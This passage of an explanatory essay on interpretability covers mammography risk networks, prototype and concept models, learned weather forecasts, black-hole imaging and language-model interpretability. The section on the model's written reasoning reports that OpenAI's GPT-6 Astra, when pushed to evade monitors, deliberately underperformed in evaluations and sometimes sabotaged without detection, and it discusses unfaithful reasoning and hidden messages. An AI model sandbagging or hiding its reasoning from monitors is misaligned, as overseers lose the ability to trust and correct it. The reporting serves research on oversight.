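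*VMRA-MaR* (2025) sets out the calculation. The network divides each image into a coarse grid and describes every cell with a list of numbers. The program flips one breast's grid so that matching tissue lies in matching cells, and then measures the difference in each cell as

d = √( (L₁ − R₁)² + (L₂ − R₂)² + … ),

where L₁, L₂ and so on are the numbers for the left breast and R₁, R₂ and so on those for the right. If a cell had only two numbers, (3, 1) on the left and (0, 5) on the right, the difference would be √(9 + 16) = 5. The program finds the largest difference and its position. Each breast has one image from above and one from the side, and the final risk score averages the results for the two views.

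Donnelly and colleagues compared the networks on about 210,000 mammograms from some 82,000 patients at Emory University. The table gives the AUCs.

| Prediction | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within one year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Cancer within five years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

AsymMirai's AUC is 0.05 lower than Mirai's in both cases, so it keeps 85% of Mirai's advantage over guessing at one year and 76% at five. This loss is larger than most of the gaps on tabular data.

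In return, the radiologist learns which spot produced the score and can compare it with the same spot in the other breast. She can discount a difference caused by a fold of skin or the way the woman stood, and check whether the spot stays the same from year to year. For 183 patients in whom AsymMirai repeatedly highlighted the same tissue, its three-year AUC was 0.92. This suggests that a score should be taken more seriously when its location is consistent, but it doesn't show that AsymMirai beats Mirai, because such patients may be easy for any model to rank. *VMRA-MaR* builds this check into its model, which raises the score if the most asymmetrical spot has hardly moved since the last screening.

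Donnelly and colleagues conclude that asymmetry is key to how Mirai works. The two networks' scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so they share roughly half of their variation. Asymmetry therefore probably accounts for a good part of Mirai's predictions, but the rest could come from something else, such as tissue density.

AsymMirai is also only partly interpretable. A radiologist can follow every step after the images become numbers, but she can't say what the numbers in a cell stand for or why one differs between left and right. *Mammo-FM* (2025) attaches the same comparison to a newer image network and trains it both to predict the actual cancers and to reproduce Mirai's scores. Imitating Mirai may recover some of the lost accuracy, but it could also pass on Mirai's mistakes.

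### Readable steps inside an image network

Other designs also put a step that people can read after a part that they can't. Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *This Looks Like That*, built one that recognises 200 species of birds. An ordinary network first describes each patch of the photograph with a list of numbers. The program then measures the distance d between each patch and a stored prototype, and turns the smallest distance into a similarity score:

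similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ),

where ε is a tiny constant. The score is high when d is close to zero and falls towards zero as d grows. Finally, the program multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species, much as a scorecard does. During training, it replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image, so that a user can look at it. She might see that the network chose a species because the bird's head resembles one stored head and its wing one stored wing.

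Requiring the networks to use prototypes lowered their accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. The model has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species, but a user who wants to know why it predicted a particular species needs to look at only that species' ten. Researchers have adapted the method to mammograms. The network compares the edge of a lump with edges that radiologists have labelled, for example as smooth or spiky, and uses the result to predict whether the lump is malignant.

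A user can see which two patches the network treated as similar, but not in what respect. Two bird heads may match in colour, shape or background blur. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) showed that ordinary file compression, or changes to an image that people can't see, can alter the similarities considerably. A person who reads a match as "this head looks like that head" may therefore be wrong about why the network made it.

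Concept bottleneck models use words instead of examples. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the calculation in two:

concepts = g(image), prediction = f(concepts).

For X-rays of arthritic knees, the bottleneck models predicted a grade of severity from ten concepts that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. They were about as accurate as a network that predicted the grade directly. On bird photographs, they were wrong in 20% to 24% of cases, compared with 17.5% for the unrestricted network. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can correct that concept and see the new grade at once. In the knee study, supplying the right values for two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

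Here f, which predicts the grade from the concepts, can be a short formula, but g, which finds the concepts in the image, is still a large network. A user can therefore see that the model found a bone spur but not how. The concepts can also carry information that their names don't suggest. The network usually gives each concept a probability. A doctor would read both 0.71 and 0.74 as "probably a bone spur", but training may have linked the higher number to another feature of the image that helps predict the grade. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) describe this leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*.

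Somebody also has to label the concepts in thousands of training images, which is possible only if doctors know what to look for. Doctors know the signs of arthritis, but they know only a few signs to look for in a mammogram taken four years before a tumour appears, such as dense tissue and asymmetry. A bottleneck made of those signs would discard whatever else Mirai uses. The loss of accuracy is therefore likely to be smallest where doctors already know which features of an image matter.

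### The word "portable"

Like the Covid-19 networks that relied on text markers, an earlier pneumonia network used something other than the patient's body. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained it on images from two American hospital systems. It had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those two systems but only 0.82 on images from a third.

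About a third of the patients at one of the two training sites had pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other. Ranking every patient from the first site above every patient from the second gave an AUC of 0.86 without using any information about the lungs. The network could tell the sites apart almost perfectly. Rudin reports that it had also picked up the word "portable", which appears on some images. Staff use a portable machine at the bedside when a patient is too ill to go to the X-ray department, so the word does predict pneumonia. But it gives a doctor no new information, and it stops working at a hospital that prints its labels differently.

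A test on held-out images from the same hospitals could not expose the problem, just as such a test could not expose the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. A test at a third hospital showed that there was a problem but did not identify it. A heat map could point to the label, and a prototype network would show the mistake even more plainly, because one of its prototypes might be a picture of the word. AsymMirai would show a radiologist that its score came from a corner of the image with no tissue. With any of these designs, a person can catch this kind of mistake by seeing where in the image the evidence lies, even if parts of the model are unreadable.

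Knowing which part of an image influenced a prediction helps less when the misleading cue is in the tissue itself. If Mirai does perform worse on one manufacturer's machines, the cause may be a difference in contrast across the whole image, which no arrow or heat map would single out. Hospitals would find that kind of failure only by measuring accuracy separately for each machine. Because the outcome takes five years to observe, they would have to use old images or wait.

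### Learned weather forecasts

Weather services find out within days whether a forecast was right. Conventional forecasts come from programs that solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on large computers, whereas a learned model has no such equations. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, has about 37 million weights and describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers, such as temperatures and wind speeds at different heights, at each of about a million points. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the present state and the state six hours earlier. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, and forty steps produce a ten-day forecast.

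The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physical model, IFS, is among the best in the world, now runs a learned model as well. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that a version that makes a single forecast, called AIFS, went into regular operation on 25 February 2025. An ensemble version, which makes many slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is, followed on 1 July. The report also finds that, for most variables, the errors of both versions are typically 5% to 15% smaller than those of IFS. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, so a learned forecast is about as good as a physical one made half a day to a day later.

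ECMWF still runs its physical model, IFS, alongside its learned model, AIFS. It introduced new versions of both on 12 May 2026, and AIFS now also predicts waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS has grid points 31 kilometres apart and IFS 9 kilometres apart, and the physical model remains indispensable for fine detail and for how the atmosphere interacts with the rest of the Earth system. Most learned models also need a physical system to work out the present state of the atmosphere from observations before they can start a forecast.

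The learned model predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better than IFS but tends to make the storms too weak. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), which compares wind forecasts, cites scores on which the learned ensemble was better in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere but worse in the southern hemisphere.

Forecasters need to know how far to trust a weather forecast of a given kind, at a given place and a given number of days ahead. They learn this from the scores of past forecasts, not from the neural network's weights. They don't read the physical model either, since it is too large to follow line by line. Developers make limited use of physical knowledge. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) added final layers that keep the outputs within physically possible bounds, and rain forecasts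 improved substantially. They could set these bounds because each output is a physical quantity with known limits, such as rainfall, which can't be negative. There is no comparable known rule for the pixels of a mammogram.

Frequent checks also reveal when a model no longer suits its inputs. When ECMWF upgraded the physical system that supplies AIFS with its starting conditions, some of the learned forecasts became worse, most of all in the Arctic. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* explains that the developers found the problem by comparing the old and new versions, and improved the results by using data from the new system. They could do both without knowing which weights were at fault.

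### Record-breaking weather

Forecast scores accumulate quickly for ordinary weather but slowly for the rare events that kill people. A physical equation applies at 45 degrees as it does at 35, whereas a learned model's training data may include no case of 45 degrees at that place. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a point on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

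Across all of that year's weather, most of the learned models that Zhang and his co-authors tested predicted temperature better than ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. For record-breaking weather, however, the physical forecast was better at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. KIT (2026), Zhang's university, quotes his co-author Sebastian Engelke as saying that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

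Within months, other researchers disputed how much this proves. The learned models in the study each produce a single forecast. Their developers had trained GraphCast to minimise squared error and the others to minimise absolute error. Suppose a town's record is 40 °C, and tomorrow's temperature has a 40% chance of being 42 °C and a 60% chance of being 37 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 39 °C. It reflects the odds perfectly, but on days that reach 42 °C it is 3 degrees too low and misses the record. The forecast with the smallest expected absolute error is the median, 37 °C, which is 5 degrees too low on those days. A forecaster who always predicted 42 °C would have no error on record days, but her average squared error over all days would be 15, compared with 6 for the 39 °C forecast. Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell therefore rewards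 exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, so they repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record. The physical model still did better. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), which Zhang co-wrote with Biegert and others, found that the ranking depends on the measure. The physical model tends to win when only observed extremes count, while the learned models generally win on measures that also count false alarms. This is because the learned models mostly err by missing extremes, and the physical model mostly errs by predicting extremes that don't happen. Neither kind of measure is neutral, since the first ignores false alarms and one of the others penalises a false alarm three times as much as a comparable miss. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based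 Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts and found that the learned models' corrected forecasts were more informative about extremes in most settings.

Probabilistic forecasts avoid the dilemma. If 20 of the 50 members of an ensemble predict a record, the forecast is 40%. The Brier score is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is 40%, a forecaster who says 40% has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Saying 0% gives 0.4 and saying 100% gives 0.6, so she does best by stating the true odds.

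*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) used such scores to compare two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical one for 2022, both with and without a standard statistical correction of the physical ensemble's average and spread. The table shows how much each ensemble improved the Brier score for heat records three days ahead, and how many records were hotter than every member of the ensemble in forecasts of up to five days.

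| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles also gave more reliable probabilities. For every 100 heat records expected from WeatherNext 2's probabilities, about 97 occurred, compared with 148 for the physical ensemble and 72 for the corrected physical ensemble. The correction is a simple formula that a forecaster can read. It removed most of the complete misses, but partly by predicting too many records.

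Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned ensembles up to ten days ahead in *Beyond the record*, also for 2022. As the margin over the old record increased, the learned models' advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. The researchers also found that changing only the data set used as the true weather could reverse the ranking of older forecasts, because two reconstructions of the same day differ slightly.

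On this evidence, learned ensembles can predict heat beyond anything in the local record, and the early conclusion against all learned models was too broad, though it may still hold for storms. Both ensemble studies cover a single year. Outsiders also can't test every model because, as Zhang told Physics World, some of the newest belong to technology companies that don't publish them.

For everyday weather, checking forecasts against outcomes largely replaces the need to understand the model. For extremes, it was not enough by itself. Researchers looking at the same outcomes drew opposite conclusions until they considered what the models had been trained to minimise. They had to understand the training goal, which fits on one line, but they didn't have to interpret 37 million weights.

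### Images of black holes

Astronomers can never compare an image of a black hole with the black hole itself, and the sparse data from the Event Horizon Telescope fit many different images. The telescope's researchers have not yet used machine learning for their official images, but they have a growing backlog. The image they published in 2019 used observations from 2017, and one published in 2025 used observations from 2021. Planned extensions would increase observing time from about a week a year to three months or more. Doboszewski and Elder ask what would justify using a fast but opaque method.

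Their model is the way the telescope's researchers already work. They run several imaging methods with many different settings and trust only the features that keep appearing. For both black holes observed so far, the results favour a ring. The bright spots on the ring move when the method changes, so the researchers treat them as artefacts. Doboszewski and Elder turn this practice into four conditions:

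- the training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities;
- researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce;
- they test the method where other methods have already given results, before using it to draw conclusions;
- its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough for observing a known black hole again at a similar resolution, even if nobody can follow the method. Anything new, such as a sharper image than before, also requires the fourth.

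A search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope archive shows how the first three conditions can be met. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails by eye, and a network trained on their results found 2,487 more candidates, of which scientists confirmed 1,701 by looking at them. The scientists didn't need to know how the network recognised a trail, because a person can see whether there is one. In a cosmology study, by contrast, a network estimated the density of matter in simulated universes to within 10% from the properties of a single galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from a different simulation program. It had apparently learned some peculiarity of the first program, and because the network is opaque, nobody can easily tell which.

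PRIMO, a learned method that has produced an image of the black hole M87* about twice as sharp as the original, meets the conditions only in part. Its algorithm is fairly easy to follow and isn't a neural network. It learns typical patterns from 30,720 simulated images and uses them to fill the gaps in the data. Doboszewski and Elder's doubts concern those simulations. For Sagittarius A*, astronomers compared their simulations with eleven observed properties, and none matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but failed when the researchers ran them for longer. The astronomers can't tell whether the mismatch comes from the physics, the measurements or the numerical methods. A method that learned from such simulations could reproduce their errors in a sharp and convincing image. The simulations work better for M87*, but PRIMO uses an estimate of the black hole's mass that rests partly on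 the 2019 image, so its agreement with that image is not fully independent evidence. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on the details that only the sharper image shows.

Agreement with earlier results is a weaker check on a prediction than an observed outcome. The only benchmark that learned methods for imaging black holes currently share is whether they reproduce the telescope's earlier results. If all the earlier methods shared an error, a network that repeated it would pass. The authors accept that risk partly because a mistaken image is unlikely to harm anybody. They think there are good reasons to prefer interpretable models in criminal justice, where a defendant may have a right to know the reasons for a decision about him.

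### Checks and meaningful inputs

The three tasks differ in when people learn the outcome and in what a single input means.

| Task | When people learn the outcome | One input |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer risk | After one to five years | The brightness of a pixel |
| Weather | After hours or days | The temperature, wind or pressure at a point |
| Black hole images | Never | A sample of a combined radio signal |

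Suppose a network in each field detected 80% of the events it was meant to detect, and that share then fell to 60%. With 36 events, the standard error of an 80% detection rate is about 6.7 percentage points, so a 20-point fall would stand out clearly. A town where it rains every third day would have 36 events in less than four months. A screening programme that sees 50 new cancers a year would have them within nine months if the network detected existing tumours, but would need about five years longer if it made five-year predictions. For a heat record that falls once in fifty years, a single town would need 1,800 years. Weather researchers shorten the wait by combining data from thousands of places, but one heatwave breaks records at many neighbouring points, so the number of independent cases is much smaller than 162,751.

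Using Mirai could also distort the outcomes used to check it, as treatment distorted the pneumonia records. If doctors order extra scans for women with high scores, they will find more cancers in those women, and find them earlier, partly because of the extra scans. The scores would then seem more accurate than they are. A hospital that used Mirai this way would need a comparison group, or other evidence that the score is based on the breast tissue.

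The inputs of a weather model have meanings, so people can detect some errors without waiting for the outcome. A forecaster can see that a map shows an impossible temperature, and a developer can rule it out in advance. Individual pixels lack such meanings, so developers of medical imaging models have to build a meaningful step into the network, such as a location, a prototype or a concept, before a doctor can check its reasoning. AsymMirai includes one such step, and its AUC is 0.05 lower than Mirai's. A weather service would have little reason to accept a similar loss, since it can measure within months whether its forecasts have become worse. For a five-year cancer prediction the loss may be worth accepting, at least until enough women in enough hospitals have been followed for long enough to show where Mirai fails.

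## Language models with billions of parameters

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. A chatbot writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The model's inputs mean something to any reader, unlike the pixels of a mammogram, but the calculation is far too large to follow. Looking at each weight in a model with 8 billion weights for one second would take more than 250 years, and 8 billion is small by current standards.

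Single neurons are little help, because many respond to unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Four neurons form six pairs, so they could represent six topics if each activated a different pair. Every neuron would then respond to three topics, say contract law, baking and football, and someone watching only that neuron couldn't tell which one the text was about. The arrangement works as long as two topics seldom come up together, because if all four neurons are active, nobody can tell which two pairs caused it.

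A scorecard or a neural network for mammograms makes one kind of prediction, so its users can at least try to list what they want from it besides accuracy. No such list could cover every use of a language model, because people use the same model to sort letters, write programs and answer medical questions. Researchers therefore usually try to explain one of a model's behaviours at a time.

### Networks with few connections

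In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, so training tends to give concepts their own neurons.

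The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task alone. It froze everything outside the circuit at its average activity, so that only the circuit could respond to the particular text. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Disabling only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the model depended on it.

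The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which it needs if it contains a second list. The circuit averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.1, for example, it would separate two opening brackets among 12 tokens (an average of 0.17) from one (0.08). But two opening brackets among 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and found the error, both in their model and in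 ordinary models of similar ability. Because nobody had seen the error before, predicting it supports the explanation much more strongly than fitting known behaviour would.

The researchers closely studied three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of one researcher's work. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability. For a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of surviving weights constant improves both. However, the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of surviving weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a model as capable as the best ordinary ones. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a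 substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models.

### A layer of named concepts

A less demanding option is to make only one layer interpretable, as in the concept bottleneck for knee arthritis. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a layer may discard useful information, which would be a serious problem for a model that has to write about any subject.

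The largest language model of this kind so far appears to be Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Its maker, a company called Guide Labs, announced it in February 2026 in *Steerling-8B* and described it at length in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Just before the output, the model rewrites its internal state as a sum of concepts. The score of each possible next token then splits exactly into three parts:

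score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

A program produced the 33,732 names by tagging millions of documents and grouping the tags. The model also has about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which it learned during training without labels. The remainder covers whatever neither kind captures. The developers tried leaving it out, but the model lost too much ability. In the finished version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one score.

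Suppose the text is "The court dismissed the" and the word "appeal" has a score of 8. Named concepts such as "appellate procedure" might contribute 3 points, unnamed concepts 4 and the remainder 1. Concepts would account for 7/8 of the score, or 0.875, close to the average of 0.876 that Guide Labs reports for Steerling-8B before it was trained to follow instructions. The figure would be the same if named concepts contributed half a point and unnamed ones 6.5, so it doesn't show how much of the output a person can explain in words. People can sometimes name the unnamed concepts afterwards, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling and one for typing errors.

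The table compares Steerling's average test scores, in per cent, with those of ordinary models of similar size. The tests for the basic models differ from those for the versions trained to follow instructions, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Basic model | Trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
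| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers, which is right for the basic model. The version that follows instructions, which most people would use, scores about 26% below the average of the other five. The concept layer may not be the cause, since the other basic models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. To isolate the layer's effect, the developers trained smaller models with and without it on the same data. The layer slightly reduced performance, and the reduction did not grow as they increased compute a thousandfold. It makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters. Pretraining took about three weeks on 320 processors. If a weight-sparse model of similar ability needed 100 times as much compute, the same processors would take almost six years.

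The tradeoff is small because so little of the model is readable. As with the bone spurs in the knee X-rays, a user can see which concepts the model found but not how it found them. In the forum post *Steerling-8B*, a pseudonymous critic objected that training the concepts to match their labels might make the model look interpretable while the concepts had no real effect on its decisions. The concepts' contributions do add up to the score, which partly addresses this objection. But leakage is still possible, as in Guide Labs' example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender.

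The company also tested the concepts by adding a concept's pattern to the model's internal state and having another language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. Adding the pattern brought out the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but made the text less coherent (0.97 against 1.59). Some of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. Further training that included such interventions raised the concept score to 1.25 and the coherence score to 1.06. This makes the concepts more useful for controlling the model, but the improvement is weaker evidence of what they do when nobody intervenes, because the model was trained to respond to interventions.

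### Feature dictionaries and circuit tracing

The usual way to study an ordinary language model is to look for its concepts after training. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its internal state h at some layer. They then train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each state from a few entries in a long dictionary of patterns. It minimises

|h − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …),

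where each d is a pattern, called a feature, and each a, which cannot be negative, is the feature's strength in this particular text. The penalty λ keeps most strengths at zero. A dictionary may have millions of entries even though the model has only thousands of neurons per layer, so concepts that share neurons can get separate entries. Finally, a person or another language model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and gives it a name. Researchers have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states in this way.

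In circuit tracing, researchers replace some of the model's layers with stand-ins that compute nearly the same output through features. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, then draw the largest contributions as a graph. If the prompt asks for the capital of the country that uses the yen, the graph might lead from "yen" through "Japan" to "Tokyo". To test this path, they could suppress the "Japan" feature in the original model, insert the "Mexico" feature and see whether the answer changes to Mexico City.

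How much of the model's behaviour a dictionary reproduces depends on the measure. Suppose a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.3 when states rebuilt from the dictionary replace the real ones at one layer, and to 8.0 when that layer passes on no information. The dictionary has then preserved 5.7 of the 6 points between 2.0 and 8.0, or 95%. But in Guide Labs' experiments, the loss of ordinary models fell only in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.06. By that rule, cutting the training compute by about nine tenths would also raise the loss from 2.0 to 2.3. The missing 5% can therefore account for much of the difference between a good model and a mediocre one.

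Gao and colleagues note that one group's circuits built from dictionary features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. They add that circuit tracing has produced clearer graphs for commercial models, but it doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and each graph covers a single prompt. The graphs may also partly reflect the researchers' choice of stand-ins for the model's components. Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between the two at every layer. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on colons at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer networks.

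*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites negative results from Korznikov and others (2026), who found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different features. They also found that random dictionaries did as well as trained ones on two common tests, detecting known concepts from a few features and changing the model's output by editing features. Guide Labs sells an alternative, so it has an interest in such findings. These results mean that passing those two tests is poor evidence for a dictionary, much as a convincing saliency map is poor evidence when a network with random weights produces one too. They don't prove that every named feature is an illusion.

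### What a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked only for the part of the model's internal state that it could express in words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how an internal pattern affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. If strengthening a pattern makes the model more likely to mention France later in many unrelated texts, the lens connects that pattern with "France" even where the word doesn't appear.

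Anthropic reports that its model Claude uses these patterns flexibly. Once "France" is active, the model can name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the patterns, Claude still conversed normally but lost what the company calls higher-order cognitive functions. Blocking the patterns provides stronger evidence than detecting a concept in the internal state, because information can be present there without affecting the output. Hugging Face's *J-Space* demonstrates the method on a small example with an open model, so outsiders can try it.

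The same experiments show that fluent writing, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts don't depend on the patterns that the lens detects. Even a perfect reading of those patterns would therefore leave most of the model's calculation unexplained, possibly including quick judgements such as whether a letter is a complaint.

### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and it can also be part of the calculation, because every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Even steps written before the answer may not have determined it, because the network also does much calculation that never appears as text.

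A tester can check whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer by adding a cause to the prompt. Suppose she adds "a professor thinks the answer is B" to 100 questions, and 40 answers change to B. If the written reasoning mentions the professor in only 10 of those 40 cases, it has left out a cause in the other 30. She can also delete or alter some of the reasoning steps. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on them.

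Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, found little evidence that models' explanations of their own reasoning are accurate. They think this is unsurprising because developers train models on explanations that people have written or approved. Those people can't see how the model works, so training rewards explanations that sound right.

Companies nevertheless monitor models' written reasoning for misconduct. The reasoning doesn't have to be a complete account for this, as long as it mentions a forbidden plan when there is one. On 3 September 2026, in *Safety overview*, OpenAI reported that such monitoring was harder with its new model, GPT-6 Astra, than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI pushed Astra to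 escape detection, OpenAI's monitors didn't notice that the model was deliberately doing badly in evaluations, and they sometimes missed sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed report as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The company says Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The cause of the less legible reasoning is uncertain. Forkast, a news site, attributes it to "recurrent depth", a design in which a model repeats calculations internally, but OpenAI doesn't mention this in its overview.

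OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. When a problem takes many steps, the model may have to write down real intermediate results to solve it. It can often sort a document into one of two categories without writing anything, so its explanation doesn't have to contain such results. A fluent paragraph about why a letter counts as a complaint therefore deserves less trust than a worked solution to a long calculation.

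### Training models to be explainable

Madsen and colleagues think that neither restricting models nor explaining them afterwards has worked well enough. Restricted neural networks are usually readable only in part. In older language models, for instance, attention weights showed how much each position in the text counted, but the network had already mixed information from neighbouring words into each position, so a high weight at "refund" did not necessarily mean that the word "refund" mattered. Researchers also keep proposing methods for explaining models afterwards that others later show to be unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues would instead train general-purpose networks so that explanations of them become faithful, and they describe three ways to do this.

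One approach is to train a model together with the method that will explain it. A selector might pick out a few words from each letter, and a classifier would see only those. This can fail if the selector learns to encode the answer in its choice of words, for example by choosing the first word of every complaint and the last word of every letter that isn't one. The classifier would then be accurate, but the chosen words wouldn't explain what makes a letter a complaint.

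A language model can also be trained so that the faithfulness of its explanations is easy to measure. If the words in an explanation matter, erasing them should change the prediction. But an ordinary classifier has not been trained on text with missing words, so its prediction may change only because the input is unfamiliar. Training on text with randomly masked words removes that problem. If erasing the five words named in an explanation lowers the probability of "complaint" from 92% to 35%, while erasing five random words lowers it to 88%, the named words clearly matter. A computer can also search for the five words with the largest effect. Researchers have done this with existing language models without changing their structure.

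The remaining proposal is that models should explain themselves, but Madsen and colleagues knew of no way to ensure that these explanations are faithful. The results for Astra suggest that greater ability alone doesn't solve the problem.

Masking has advanced further with Steerling-8B, which Madsen helped to develop. The model learns by filling in masked tokens throughout its training, so text with gaps is normal input for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also builds on this idea to define an explanation as faithful if it predicts, to within a stated margin, how the output will change under an intervention that training has prepared the model for. None of the paper's four main measures of interpretability tests whether Steerling's explanations in terms of input words meet this definition, so the evidence for those explanations is weaker than the evidence for its concepts.

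### One narrow prediction

An employer that uses a language model only to decide whether job applications meet the advertised requirements needs to know whether the model also applies requirements that weren't advertised, but not how it does unrelated tasks such as writing poems. Madsen and colleagues cite Fuller and others' investigation of automated hiring, which found a hospital that accepted only applicants with programming experience for jobs entering patients' data. Elsewhere, a system rejected applicants for a clerk's job unless they mentioned polishing floors. Tests for known kinds of bias would have missed both requirements.

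With a large model, the employer can alter applications and rerun them, as the bank could with postcodes. It could add "programming" to 500 applications and count how many rejections turn into acceptances. A complete account of the decision isn't yet feasible, given that it took a day to work out a circuit for counting brackets in a small sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest coupling a sparse model to a large one for a narrow set of tasks only, which might eventually give a fuller account.

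A small dedicated model could make the extra requirement visible. A logistic regression on word counts gives every word a weight, and anyone who sorted the words by weight would find "programming" near the top. Such a model is enough when the words alone determine the answer, but it can't easily distinguish "I am a registered nurse" from "I worked with a registered nurse".

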